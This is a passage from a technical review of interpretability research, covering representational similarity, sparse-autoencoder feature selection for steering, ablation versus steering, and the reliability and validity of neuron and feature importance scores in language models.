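A slightly rescaled version of the original network reaches the smallest possible sum, about 5.7. Rotating its hidden layer and undoing the rotation in W₂ leaves both terms unchanged, so every rotated version also reaches the minimum. Braun and colleagues proved that hidden layers at the minimum can differ only by rotations and reflections. Since these don't affect CKA, any two networks that are as robust as possible to noise in their weights have hidden layers with a CKA of 1. Noise in the input imposes no such restriction, because its effect depends only on the product W₂W₁, which is the same for every version of the network.

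Non-linear networks have some of the same freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, then adjusted it until its hidden activities for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. The adjustment didn't change the predicted label of any training image. In related tests, altering networks while keeping their function exactly the same generally made them more sensitive to noise in the weights. The theory describes which networks are possible but doesn't cover which ones training finds. Braun and colleagues suggest that training may favour robust solutions. If it does, similar hidden layers would be partly a sign of robustness and not just of a shared function.

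### Two definitions of similarity

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, though not the reverse. This seems to contradict the result above, but they define both terms by information. Two layers are representationally similar if they contain the same information about the input, and functionally similar for a task if they contain the same information about the correct answer. Since the input determines the answer, two layers with the same information about the input must have the same information about the answer. The reverse fails because two layers can share all the information relevant to the task and still differ in irrelevant detail.

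The two hidden layers in the example are representationally similar in this sense, because Q converts one into the other and Q⁻¹ converts it back, but they are clearly different by CKA. The network that swaps its outputs differs in function from the original by Braun and colleagues' definition, which compares actual outputs. By Almudévar and Ortega's definition, the two networks' hidden layers are functionally similar, because either could support either output with the right readout. The results are compatible because the first definition concerns what a network does with its present weights, while the second concerns what a readout could do with the information available.

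In practice, Almudévar and Ortega limit the comparison to information that a chosen type of conversion, such as a linear map, can extract. They tested this on 58 image classifiers, none of which were transformers. Among the fully connected classifiers, CKA agreed closely with a score based on how well a rotation and rescaling could turn one layer's activities into the other's (R² = 0.937). They treat CKA as an empirical stand-in for their definition, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a high CKA score.

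Their guarantee also allows a fitted conversion between the layers, which pruning without healing does not. If we remove the first layer of the new network, W₂ receives the input directly, and the output for (0, 1) becomes (−10, 10), even though the input and the hidden layer hold the same information. Replacing W₂ with the identity restores the network's original outputs. Healing can make this kind of adjustment, which may be why it evens out the differences between pruning criteria.

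If a layer's output is identical to its input, removing the layer changes nothing. If the two are only very similar, the layer makes a small change by the chosen measure, so it's reasonable to try removing it before others. Whether that change matters depends on how strongly later layers amplify it and which tasks depend on it. If the input and output can only be converted into each other, a retrained model might work without the layer, but the existing model may still need it.

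## What activates a sparse-autoencoder feature and what the feature does

Selectivity and importance are hard to compare using neurons or layers. Because of superposition, ablating one neuron can disturb several features without fully removing any of them. Researchers who study language models have therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which learn a new set of units, also called features, from the model's activity. If superposition is why selectivity predicts importance so poorly, it should predict importance better for these learned features.

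A sparse autoencoder takes the model's state x at one layer and computes

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here a is a long list of feature activities, nearly all of them zero for any one token, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x. The function σ is a ReLU or something similar. Every feature has two sets of weights. Its encoder weights determine what activates it, and its decoder direction (a column of W_dec) is what it adds to the state when it is active. In the standard version, training minimises

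‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Neither term involves the model's predictions, so a feature may help reconstruct the state even if later layers make little use of it.

### Input and output scores

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) compared what activates a feature with what it promotes. They sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 language models, giving 2,600 features from the 2-billion-parameter model and 4,200 from the 9-billion-parameter model. They then applied the model's final readout to each feature's decoder direction, a technique known as the logit lens. This ranks all tokens by how strongly the feature would promote them if it acted on the output directly. Both of their scores use the top 20 tokens, here called the feature's list.

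For the input score, they took 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and picked the token in each where its activity peaks:

input score = (peak tokens that are on the list) / (all peak tokens)

If 37 of 45 peak tokens are on the list, the score is 0.82.

For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature's activity by ten times the highest activity of any feature. Let p be the probability of the listed token that the model then ranks highest, r its rank, and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary:

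P = (1 − r/V) · p

output score = P with the feature raised − P without

Any token with a substantial probability ranks near the top, so the bracketed term is nearly 1. The score is therefore roughly the increase in probability for the best-placed token on the list.

| Depth in the model | Input scores | Output scores |
|---|---|---|
| First half | Mostly high | Near zero |
| Middle | Low | Low |
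| Last third | Near zero | Much higher |

Most features scored near zero on at least one of the two measures. Arad and colleagues say that "a few" scored high on both, but don't give a proportion. Steering with these features often produced words that go with the feature's top token instead of the token itself. For example, a feature whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

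Selective features can still have an effect despite this separation. For example, a feature that is active only on "New" and promotes "York" is perfectly selective, but its input score is 0 because "New" is not among the tokens it promotes. To score high on both measures, a feature must promote the same tokens that activate it. This is seldom useful for predicting the next token because text rarely repeats a token immediately, so the definitions themselves make high scores on both unlikely.

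A feature with a low output score can also change the output. One feature in layer 8 of the smaller model is active on "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues strongly increased its activation, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Later layers apparently used the feature as information about the input. The output score doesn't capture such indirect effects unless the resulting tokens are on the feature's list.

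### Steering with selected features

Steering means changing the text a model generates by altering its internal activity. Arad and colleagues steered with one feature at a time, let the model continue 50 short openings by up to 20 tokens each, and counted how many tokens from the feature's list appeared in each continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size did not significantly improve the average. Using only features from later layers raised it to about 0.8, so depth explains part of the gain. Selecting by output score also helped within those layers.

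This test is partly circular, because the output score and the count use the same list of tokens. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, is more independent. A language model gives the steered text three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the intended concept, reading fluently and following the instruction. The final score is their harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low.

| Method, Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
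|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder features with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement over the original result, but compared with their own rerun, selection raised the score by 86 per cent in layer 20 and 21 per cent in layer 31. The averages after selection also leave out concepts whose features failed the threshold, and these may be harder to steer towards. The output score is useful for choosing features, but the measured benefit depends heavily on the baseline.

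### Interpretability across 90 autoencoders

A feature is easier to interpret if a short description predicts when it will be active. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether autoencoders with more interpretable features are also better for steering. The researchers trained 90 autoencoders, 30 for each of three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe each feature from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering with the AxBench score, using 100 features from each autoencoder.

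The rank correlation between an autoencoder's interpretability and its performance at steering was 0.298 (95 per cent interval 0.16 to 0.42). This is Kendall's coefficient, the share of autoencoder pairs that both measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without ties, 0.298 means that the more interpretable autoencoder in a pair was also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time.

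| Autoencoders compared | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 |
| About 50 features active per token | 0.54 |
| About 160 or 320 active | 0.18 |
| About 520 active | −0.22 |
| About 820 active | −0.05 |

The relation was clearest for the sparsest autoencoders, but each sparsity level has only 15 autoencoders, and the two negative correlations could easily be due to chance. The correlations also compare autoencoders rather than features, so they don't show whether the more interpretable features within one autoencoder are better for steering. The relation within an autoencoder could differ from the relation across autoencoders, just as correlations within a layer can differ from those pooled over layers.

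Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much raising each one changes the model's confidence about the next token:

C = average of −ln p over the k most likely next tokens

They kept features with a large change in C in either direction. Unlike the output score, the change in C doesn't require a list of tokens, so it can register indirect effects. It can still miss a large effect that leaves the probabilities equally concentrated. For example, raising a feature could change the answer by swapping the probabilities of "Mary" and "John" without changing C.

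| Average steering score | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting features by confidence beat selecting them by output score in all three models. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52 per cent, but the scores in the table imply improvements of 41, 37 and 13 per cent. They may have averaged the percentages over individual autoencoders. They also tried several subsets of features for each autoencoder and kept the one that steered best, which probably inflates the result.

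The correlation between interpretability and the percentage gain in steering score from selection was −0.069, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.07, which includes zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes among the most effective features. But a correlation with the gain does not show how interpretability relates to the steering score after selection. If selection raises one autoencoder's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and a more interpretable one's from 0.20 to 0.40, the more interpretable one gains less (100 per cent instead of 200) but is still better for steering. The original correlation could therefore have survived selection. Correlating interpretability with the final scores would be enough to test this.

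### Three scores for the same feature

A direct comparison needs scores for single features. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, provide some as part of a test of AI agents. Each agent had to find the feature that best represents a given concept, such as Portuguese text or property listings, among 131,072 features in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. There were 20 tasks, and ten agents attempted each one three times. The benchmark scores the chosen feature in three ways:

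activation rank = 100 · 2r_ref / (r + r_ref)

activation selectivity = 100 · max(0, 2·AUROC − 1)

steering = 100 · max(0, (T − T_control) / 4)

In the first formula, r is the feature's average position when all features are ranked by their activity on texts with the concept, and r_ref is the same average for a reference feature. AUROC is the probability that a text with the concept activates the feature more than a text without it, so 0.5 is chance. T is a language model's rating, from 0 to 4, of how much of the concept appears in the steered text. T_control is the higher of two ratings, one for unsteered text and one for text steered in a random direction.

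Averaged over the tasks, the best agents scored 75 for rank, 93 for selectivity and 31 for steering, compared with 100, 99 and 58 for the reference features. Across the ten agents, the Spearman correlation of average scores, calculated from the published rankings, is 0.88 between rank and selectivity, 0.73 between selectivity and steering, and 0.44 between rank and steering. These correlations mostly reflect overall skill at the task, since an agent that searches well tends to find features that score higher on all three measures. Differences between agents in steering were also often smaller than the variation between runs.

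Individual features show how far apart the scores can be. The table gives four features that agents chose for Portuguese in layer 9.

| Chosen by | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the reference feature) | 100 | 100 | 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 100 | 89 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31 | 92 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.1 | 42 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's feature separated Portuguese from other texts perfectly. It was only weakly active, with an average position of 643 compared with 13 for the reference, but it steered slightly better. A feature therefore doesn't need to be strongly active to steer strongly, which makes sense because steering supplies the activity from outside.

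Two features for property listings in layer 20 had perfect selectivity, but their steering scores were 39 and 94. A third had a lower selectivity of 83 and a steering score of 90. Some of the difference in steering scores may arise because Tan and colleagues steered the reference feature, which scored 39, at a fixed strength but tuned the strength for the other two on practice prompts. The steering score also does not measure text quality, and the two higher-scoring features produced broken or repetitive output in 52.5 and 32.5 per cent of cases.

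Near-perfect selectivity is common among the reference features, partly because Tan and colleagues had checked most of them on the same texts they used for scoring. When almost all candidates separate the concept from other texts, selectivity can't predict which will steer well. It can still rule out poor candidates, such as Claude Opus 5's feature for Portuguese.

### Similar features and easier steering

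Similarity between features might add information that selectivity lacks. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours. They then steered with the feature at increasing strengths to find the lowest that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

Features with closer neighbours generally needed less strength. The table gives the Spearman correlation between neighbour similarity and the strength required.

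| Model | Layer | Depth | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 77% | −0.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 | 85% | −0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 48% | −0.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36 | 86% | −0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 47% | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 72% | −0.22 |

The relation disappeared in layer 24 of the smaller Gemma model, where steering often made the text incoherent. In Qwen3 8B, similarity predicted whether steering a feature could reach the threshold, but not how strong the steering had to be.

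Khan and colleagues had narrowed the candidates to features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, and then to those that passed a check like the output score. Similarity therefore added information beyond those two filters. It helped to rank features but did not predict the required strength, and they tested only nine strengths, including zero. Their keyword test also recognised only 57.5 per cent of refusals, which adds noise to the correlations.

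They explain the result geometrically. If two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, adding 10 units along the first also adds 6 units along the second. When both features promote refusal, the second adds to the steering effect. Features with similar directions that promote the same behaviour therefore make steering stronger but, like redundant units, reduce the effect of ablation.

Similarity in when features are active was much less informative. It correlated with the required strength but added no information once Khan and colleagues accounted for how rarely each feature was active. However, they measured this similarity on only 99 prompts, and many features were never active on any of them.

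*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) combined similarity with selectivity. Common methods rank features by how much their activity differs between examples of the desired and undesired behaviour, then steer with the top group. Liu and colleagues found that adding more features from such a ranking eventually stopped helping or made steering worse. When they kept the top 50 features and added 50 chosen at random from ranks 50 to 150, some of the resulting groups steered better than the top 100.

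One possible reason is feature splitting, in which an autoencoder divides a broad concept among several similar features. Some of these may rank low even though they would help with steering. Liu and colleagues therefore filled part of the group with the nearest neighbours of high-ranking features, giving less similar neighbours less weight.

They added this step to four selection methods and tested each on three tasks: making text positive or negative, making it less toxic, and controlling which of two conflicting sources of knowledge a model uses. In Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, success rates rose in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points, with a median of about 1.2. In Gemma 3 12B, they rose in 11 of 12. Many of the gains are too small to mean much individually, but gains this consistent are unlikely to all be due to chance.

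A control on the detoxification task supports the role of similarity. Success rates in Gemma 2 2B were 68 to 72 per cent with the neighbours, 66 to 70 per cent with the original rankings, and 64 to 69 per cent with random features in place of the neighbours. Combining selectivity with similarity therefore did slightly better than selectivity alone. Feature splitting may not be the whole explanation, because some neighbours seem unrelated in meaning. For example, a feature for differing perspectives in relationships had a neighbour for technical errors in programming, with a cosine similarity of 0.44.

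### Ablating features for names

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) provides evidence from ablation. Munigety gave GPT-2 small the kind of task Li and Janson used, completing a sentence with the right one of two names. Munigety then trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's state at the last token and found features that were much more active when a particular name was the right answer.

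Ablating such a feature lowered the model's preference for the corresponding name by 0.7 logits, the units of the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. That was about a fifth of the intact model's average preference for the right name, which was 3.73 logits. The effect was specific to the name, as the feature's selectivity would suggest. But when Munigety removed 15 name features at once, the model still chose the right name on 98 per cent of prompts.

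Accuracy understates the damage here, because an answer changes only when the whole margin disappears. Even so, the result shows that the model could choose correctly without those 15 features. They explained only 31 per cent of the variance in the state, compared with 99.7 per cent for the full autoencoder, so other features could easily have carried the same information.

More selective name features also tended to have less effect, with a correlation of −0.56 between selectivity and causal force. If this correlation was calculated from the 15 features, its 95 per cent confidence interval is about −0.83 to −0.07. The correlation is negative, like those for units in image classifiers, but it comes from one small model on one narrow task, and all the features compared were already selective.

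Munigety also changed the names, objects and wording in the prompts. The features' effects weakened substantially, even when the features were still active in the same way. The same activity can therefore have different effects in different contexts, so a selectivity score from one set of prompts may not show when a feature stops mattering.

### Adding activity and removing it

Ablation and steering both intervene on the model, but ablation tests the effect of removing a feature's existing activity, while steering in most of these experiments tests the effect of adding activity, often more than the feature normally has.

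| Features on this input | Output | After ablating one feature | After adding 1 to one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, active at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One feature, inactive | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two duplicates, both active at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the feature is essential, but raising it further has no effect. In the second, the feature is off, so ablating it does nothing, while steering it has its full effect. In the third, neither ablation nor steering has any effect, although both duplicate features carry the relevant information. Steering either one would work if both were off.

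The output score resembles the second row, because most features are inactive on a prompt as short and neutral as "In my experience,". It measures what a feature can do when researchers force it to be active. A high score doesn't show whether the model relies on that feature in ordinary text.

Strong steering can also put the model in a state it never normally reaches, as an unsuitable replacement value does in ablation. Khan and colleagues discarded about 24 per cent of the steering results in layer 20 because the text had become degenerate. An effect that appears only at such strengths is weak evidence of what the feature does in normal use.

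The steering results come from studies of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, while the ablation results come from GPT-2 small, so these results can't establish how often the same features rank highly on both measures. A fair comparison would ablate each feature on text where it is active, then steer with it on text where it is inactive, raising it only to levels it reaches naturally.

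## How reliable importance scores are

If features' ablation scores correlate only weakly with their steering scores, the two scores may reflect different properties of the same features, or one of them may be mostly noise. To tell which, researchers need to know how consistent each score is when they measure it again on new data.

### How noise lowers a correlation

Suppose that each measured score is a true value plus a random error. The score's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between units, so it runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). If the errors are independent of the true values and of each other, they increase the variance of each score but leave the covariance between the scores unchanged. The correlation therefore shrinks:

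observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

This shrinkage is called attenuation. If the true correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.4, researchers will observe about 0.36.

A common way to estimate reliability is to split the data in half, compute the scores separately on each half, and correlate the two sets. Each half contains less data than the whole and is therefore noisier, so the Spearman-Brown formula adjusts the correlation r between the halves:

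reliability of the full score = 2r / (1 + r)

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, used both formulas to test whether noise could explain a lack of correlation between models. They put meaningless text before exam questions and recorded how much each question's accuracy changed in eight language models. On one exam, the average correlation between different models' changes was 0.00. Within each model, the changes measured on two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.87, which implies a reliability of at least 0.75. With that reliability, a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have produced a measured correlation of at least 0.22, so the models did differ in which questions were affected.

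Errors that two scores share can instead make unrelated properties appear correlated. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* derives the correlation for this case by adding the variance of the shared error to the covariance, or subtracting it if the error pushes the scores in opposite directions. If two unrelated properties each have a true variance of 1, a separate error variance of 0.5 and a shared error variance of 0.5, their observed correlation is 0.5 / 2, or 0.25, rather than zero. Selectivity and importance could share errors if researchers compute both on the same images, because a few unusual images may affect both scores.

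### Single neurons and groups of neurons

Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, measured the reliability of importance scores in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and 250,880 neurons. The model solves school mathematics problems by writing out its reasoning before the answer. Mishra scored single neurons and groups of neurons by the rise in loss on the reasoning text, once on each half of the data, then computed the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores.

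The first two columns below give Mishra's results, and the others apply the two formulas, assuming that selectivity has no measurement error.

| Neurons per group | Correlation between halves | Reliability of full score | Highest observable correlation | Observed if the true correlation is −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.11 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| 30 | 0.367 | 0.54 | 0.73 | −0.37 |
| 100 | 0.781 | 0.88 | 0.94 | −0.47 |

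For single neurons, even a perfect relation between selectivity and importance would produce an observed correlation of only about 0.33. The formulas are exact for Pearson correlations under the assumptions above, but Mishra uses rank correlations, so the calculated values are only illustrative.

The reliability estimates are uncertain. For groups of three neurons, the correlation between halves was −0.366, although true reliability can't be negative. If the estimate for single neurons came from a sample of 50, its 95 per cent confidence interval would be about −0.22 to 0.33, and the maximum observable correlation could be as high as 0.7.

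Scores for single neurons are so unreliable because the neurons' effects are tiny. The median effect on the loss was 0.000024, while a sham change no larger than rounding error changed the loss by about 0.0001. Larger groups of neurons have larger effects, which can be distinguished from rounding error. This is an advantage of ablating groups, as Hayne and colleagues did in image classifiers, but even a reliable score for a group doesn't show which of its neurons matter.

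Mishra says that single effects are uninformative because neurons cancel one another. Removing a group of 100 neurons raised the loss in 45 of 50 groups, but the sum of the members' separate effects was negative in all 50 and typically about ten times as large as the group's effect. Cancellation alone explains this poorly, because effects that cancelled would add up to roughly zero. The consistently negative sums suggest either interactions between neurons or a small systematic error in the single scores. An error of −0.00001 per neuron, a tenth of the rounding background, adds up to −0.001 over 100 neurons.

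Mishra's single-neuron scores, estimated from gradients, also failed a check against actual ablation. The Spearman correlation was 0.65, which is below Mishra's standard but well above the ceiling of 0.33. The check drew neurons from across the ranking, so the few important ones probably counted for more than they would in the whole population. The gradient and ablation scores may also have shared errors if they were computed on the same text.

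Even an unreliable ranking can identify the most important neurons. When Mishra removed the top 1 per cent of neurons by estimated importance, the loss rose by 0.70, compared with at most 0.085 for random groups. Researchers who find a low correlation between selectivity and importance should therefore also check whether selectivity identifies the few neurons whose removal clearly damages the network.

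Measured importance also depends on which part of the output is scored. Mishra ranked the attention heads of the same model by how much removing each one raised the loss on the final answer. By then the model has usually stated the answer in its reasoning, so the loss is close to zero and there is little to measure. One head accounted for 97 per cent of the total importance and came first in all five samples of data, but the ranking was a poor guide to the other heads. When Mishra used it to choose 40 of the 336 heads to remove, accuracy was 27.6 percentage points lower than with a ranking based on the loss on the reasoning text.

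### A stable score can be wrong

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared stability with validity for seven ways of ranking the rows of a language model's weight matrices. Each row produces one number in a layer's output. They ranked the rows from all layers together, set the weights of some rows to zero, and measured perplexity without retraining.

They removed rows starting from the lowest-ranked and, separately, from the highest-ranked, as Amjad and colleagues had done with units. Four of their scores were simple baselines: random numbers, the average size of a row's weights, its average absolute activity, and Wanda, which combines weight size with the typical size of the inputs. Two more came from attribution methods, which estimate how much each row contributes to the prediction. Relevance propagation distributes the output score backwards through the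 layers, and integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of steps from a zero baseline. The seventh score averages the ranks from these two methods.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which has a perplexity of 10.6 when intact. Stability is the Spearman correlation between scores from 8 text samples and scores from 128.

| Score | Stability | Perplexity, lowest 30% removed | Perplexity, highest 30% removed |
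|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1.40 million |
| Average of both attribution ranks | 0.945 | 66 | 1.54 million |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 | 8.32 million |
| Random | Not applicable | 762,286 | 645,432 |

An importance score can be stable and still fail to identify which rows a model can lose. Mean activation ranked the rows almost identically with 8 samples and with 128, but removing the rows it ranked lowest left Llama 3 with a perplexity slightly worse than the roughly 128,000 it would get by guessing uniformly among the tokens in its vocabulary. The attribution scores were less stable but much better at finding rows the model could lose. Weight size is perfectly stable because it uses no data, yet removing its lowest-ranked rows did more damage than removing random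 ones.

The stability figures are probably a little too high, because the 128 samples include the 8 they are compared with. Comparing two independent halves of the samples would be a better test. But the overlap can't explain why using the most stable scores caused so much more damage.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found a similar mismatch for circuits, the sets of components that a method rates as most important for a task. In one model, Gemma 3 12B, two halves of the data gave similar circuits for open-ended judgements, but the circuits reproduced almost none of the model's behaviour. The paper warns against using agreement between halves to measure a circuit's quality.

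### How to measure validity

Eswar and colleagues summarise a score's validity as the perplexity after removing its highest-ranked rows minus the perplexity after removing its lowest-ranked rows. This difference is misleading because the first perplexity is so much larger that it hides the second. In Qwen3 8B, weight size has the largest difference of the seven scores, 1.65 billion, even though removing its lowest-ranked rows raised perplexity to 7.4 million. Dividing the first perplexity by the second is more sensible, and gives about 225 for weight size, 4,700 for mean activation, 52,000 for relevance propagation and 117,000 for integrated gradients.

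Perplexity after removing the lowest-ranked rows is easier to interpret, but it can disagree with task accuracy. In Llama 3.1 8B, choosing rows by relevance propagation kept perplexity far lower than removing them at random, yet average accuracy on eight tasks was 29 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for random removal and 67 per cent for the intact model. The baselines could also do well when few rows were removed. In Gemma 3 12B, removing the 10 per cent of rows with the lowest mean activation left average accuracy unchanged at 69.2 per cent, while using integrated gradients to choose the rows lowered it to 65.2 per cent. When 20 per cent of rows were removed by mean activation, accuracy fell to 29 per cent.

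Pooling the layers probably explains part of the difference between scores. Eswar and colleagues ran a control that removed as many rows from each layer as an attribution method would, but chose them at random.

| Perplexity, lowest 30% removed | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 830 | 724 |
| Random rows, same number per layer | 459 | 649 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 229 |
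| Random rows, same number per layer | 1,301 | 3,239 |

For relevance propagation, random rows did slightly better than the ones it selected when the number taken from each layer was the same. Its advantage over the baselines therefore came from how many rows it took from each layer, not from its ranking within layers. Integrated gradients did pick better rows within layers than random selection. Mean activation may have failed partly because typical activity differs between layers, so a single ranking across layers could remove too much of some of them. Running the same control for mean activation would test that.

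### What combining two methods gained

Averaging the ranks from the two attribution methods gave the lowest perplexity in four of five models. The next table compares the averaged ranks with each method alone when the lowest 30 per cent of rows are removed. Accuracy is averaged over the eight tasks.

| Model | Perplexity, relevance propagation | Perplexity, integrated gradients | Perplexity, average of ranks | Accuracy, better single method | Accuracy, average of ranks |
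|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 288 | 603 | 149 | 30.9% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 599 | 993 | 120 | 28.6% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 830 | 98 | 66 | 38.3% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 724 | 229 | 187 | 35.5% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 514 | 135 | 141 | 46.2% | 50.3% |

Accuracy improved less consistently, rising in three models and falling slightly in two. In Llama 3.2 3B, the benefit also depended on how much was removed. With 10 per cent removed, averaging the ranks gave an accuracy of 32.2 per cent, compared with 52.6 per cent for integrated gradients alone.

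Eswar and colleagues tested whether the gain came from the information in both rankings by shuffling the integrated gradients ranks before averaging. In Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity was 119 with the shuffled ranks and 66 with the real ones, so the integrated gradients ranking contributed useful information. But relevance propagation alone gave 830, so averaging it with noise was enough to produce a large improvement. The fairest estimate of the combination's gain is therefore the improvement over the better single method, from 98 to 66.

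They also removed only the rows that both methods placed in their lowest 30 per cent, which gave a perplexity of 10.7, almost the same as the intact model's. As described, this set is smaller than 30 per cent of the rows, and the overlap between the two methods suggests it is about 20 per cent. Removing 20 per cent by average rank gave a perplexity of 30, so requiring both methods to agree still appears to help. This is surprising, because removing 10 per cent by average rank gave a perplexity of 16, and most of those rows should be in the set on which the methods agree. Knowing how many rows they removed would help to explain this.

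The amount removed matters even more for another of Eswar and colleagues' controls, which removed only the rows that one method placed in its lowest 30 per cent and the other did not. They report that removing the rows chosen only by relevance propagation gave a perplexity of 28, better than the 66 for average rank, and conclude that disagreement carries a stronger causal signal. But these rows make up only about 10 per cent of the model. Removing 10 per cent by average rank gave a perplexity of 16, so the advantage disappears when the amounts are similar.

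### Agreement between scores

Two scores that agree could both be valid or share a fault. In Llama 3.1 8B, Wanda and mean activation had a Spearman correlation of 0.88, and using either to choose dispensable rows did enormous damage. The two attribution methods agreed less, at 0.65, but were more valid. Mean activation and integrated gradients had a correlation of −0.44. Both are stable, so sampling noise explains almost none of this disagreement. Opposite trends with depth may explain some of it, since the correlations pool all layers.

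Attribution methods that aim to measure the same thing don't always agree. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared two methods for estimating importance and found an average correlation of only 0.36 on the same example, so differences in the sample can't explain the low correlation. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (the components in both as a share of those in either), while one method's circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method could therefore affect the circuit more than the choice of task does.

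Scores that differ between examples aren't necessarily noisy either, because a model may use different neurons for different inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* selected the top 10 per cent of components for each example and measured what share of them was selected for at least half of all examples. The median share was 88.6 per cent for attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, but 3.9 per cent for neurons. On most tasks, ablating the few neurons that recurred still did considerably more damage than ablating the same number of random neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) likewise found that importance scores vary between inputs even when researchers calculate the effects exactly. Averaging over a small sample and keeping only the components above a cutoff can turn small differences in scores into large differences between circuits.

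Groups of top-ranked neurons can have consistent effects even when they share few neurons. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) estimated the importance of neurons for 46 tasks in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. The top 0.1 per cent of neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9 per cent for two tasks in the same domain, compared with 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. When Han and colleagues ablated the top neurons for one task, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 per cent on other tasks in its domain, but by only 2.5 per cent on tasks in other domains.

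This is good evidence of validity because the researchers chose the neurons using one task and measured the damage on another. It doesn't show that the ranking of individual neurons within the top group is reliable. Researchers therefore need separate tests for stability (repeating the measurement on new data), validity (ablating the chosen units) and agreement between scores (comparing the score with others).

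### The correlations from 2018

Noise could have weakened the correlations that Morcos and colleagues found, as Barrett and colleagues suspected. Those correlations came from ablating single units, and the language-model scores were least reliable for single units. But each of the 2,816 feature maps in the CIFAR-10 network was a much larger part of its network than one of the language model's 250,880 neurons, so the CIFAR-10 importance scores may well have been more reliable.

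Since a true correlation can't be stronger than −1, an observed correlation of −0.428 means that the product of the two measures' reliabilities must be at least 0.18. The true correlation depends on how far the product is above that limit. If selectivity had a reliability of 0.95 and importance 0.5, the true correlation would be about −0.62. If the reliability of importance were 0.25 instead, it would be −0.88. For the MNIST network, where the observed correlation is 0.095, the same assumptions would give a true correlation of 0.14 or 0.19.

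Without reliability figures for those networks, we cannot choose among these values. Independent errors would make the observed correlations too weak, shared errors could make them too strong, and correcting for either would not remove the effect of pooling layers. Researchers could address both kinds of error by splitting the test images in half and correlating selectivity on one half with importance on the other. Comparing each measure with itself across the halves would provide the missing reliabilities, and doing this separately for each layer would keep trends with depth out of the result.
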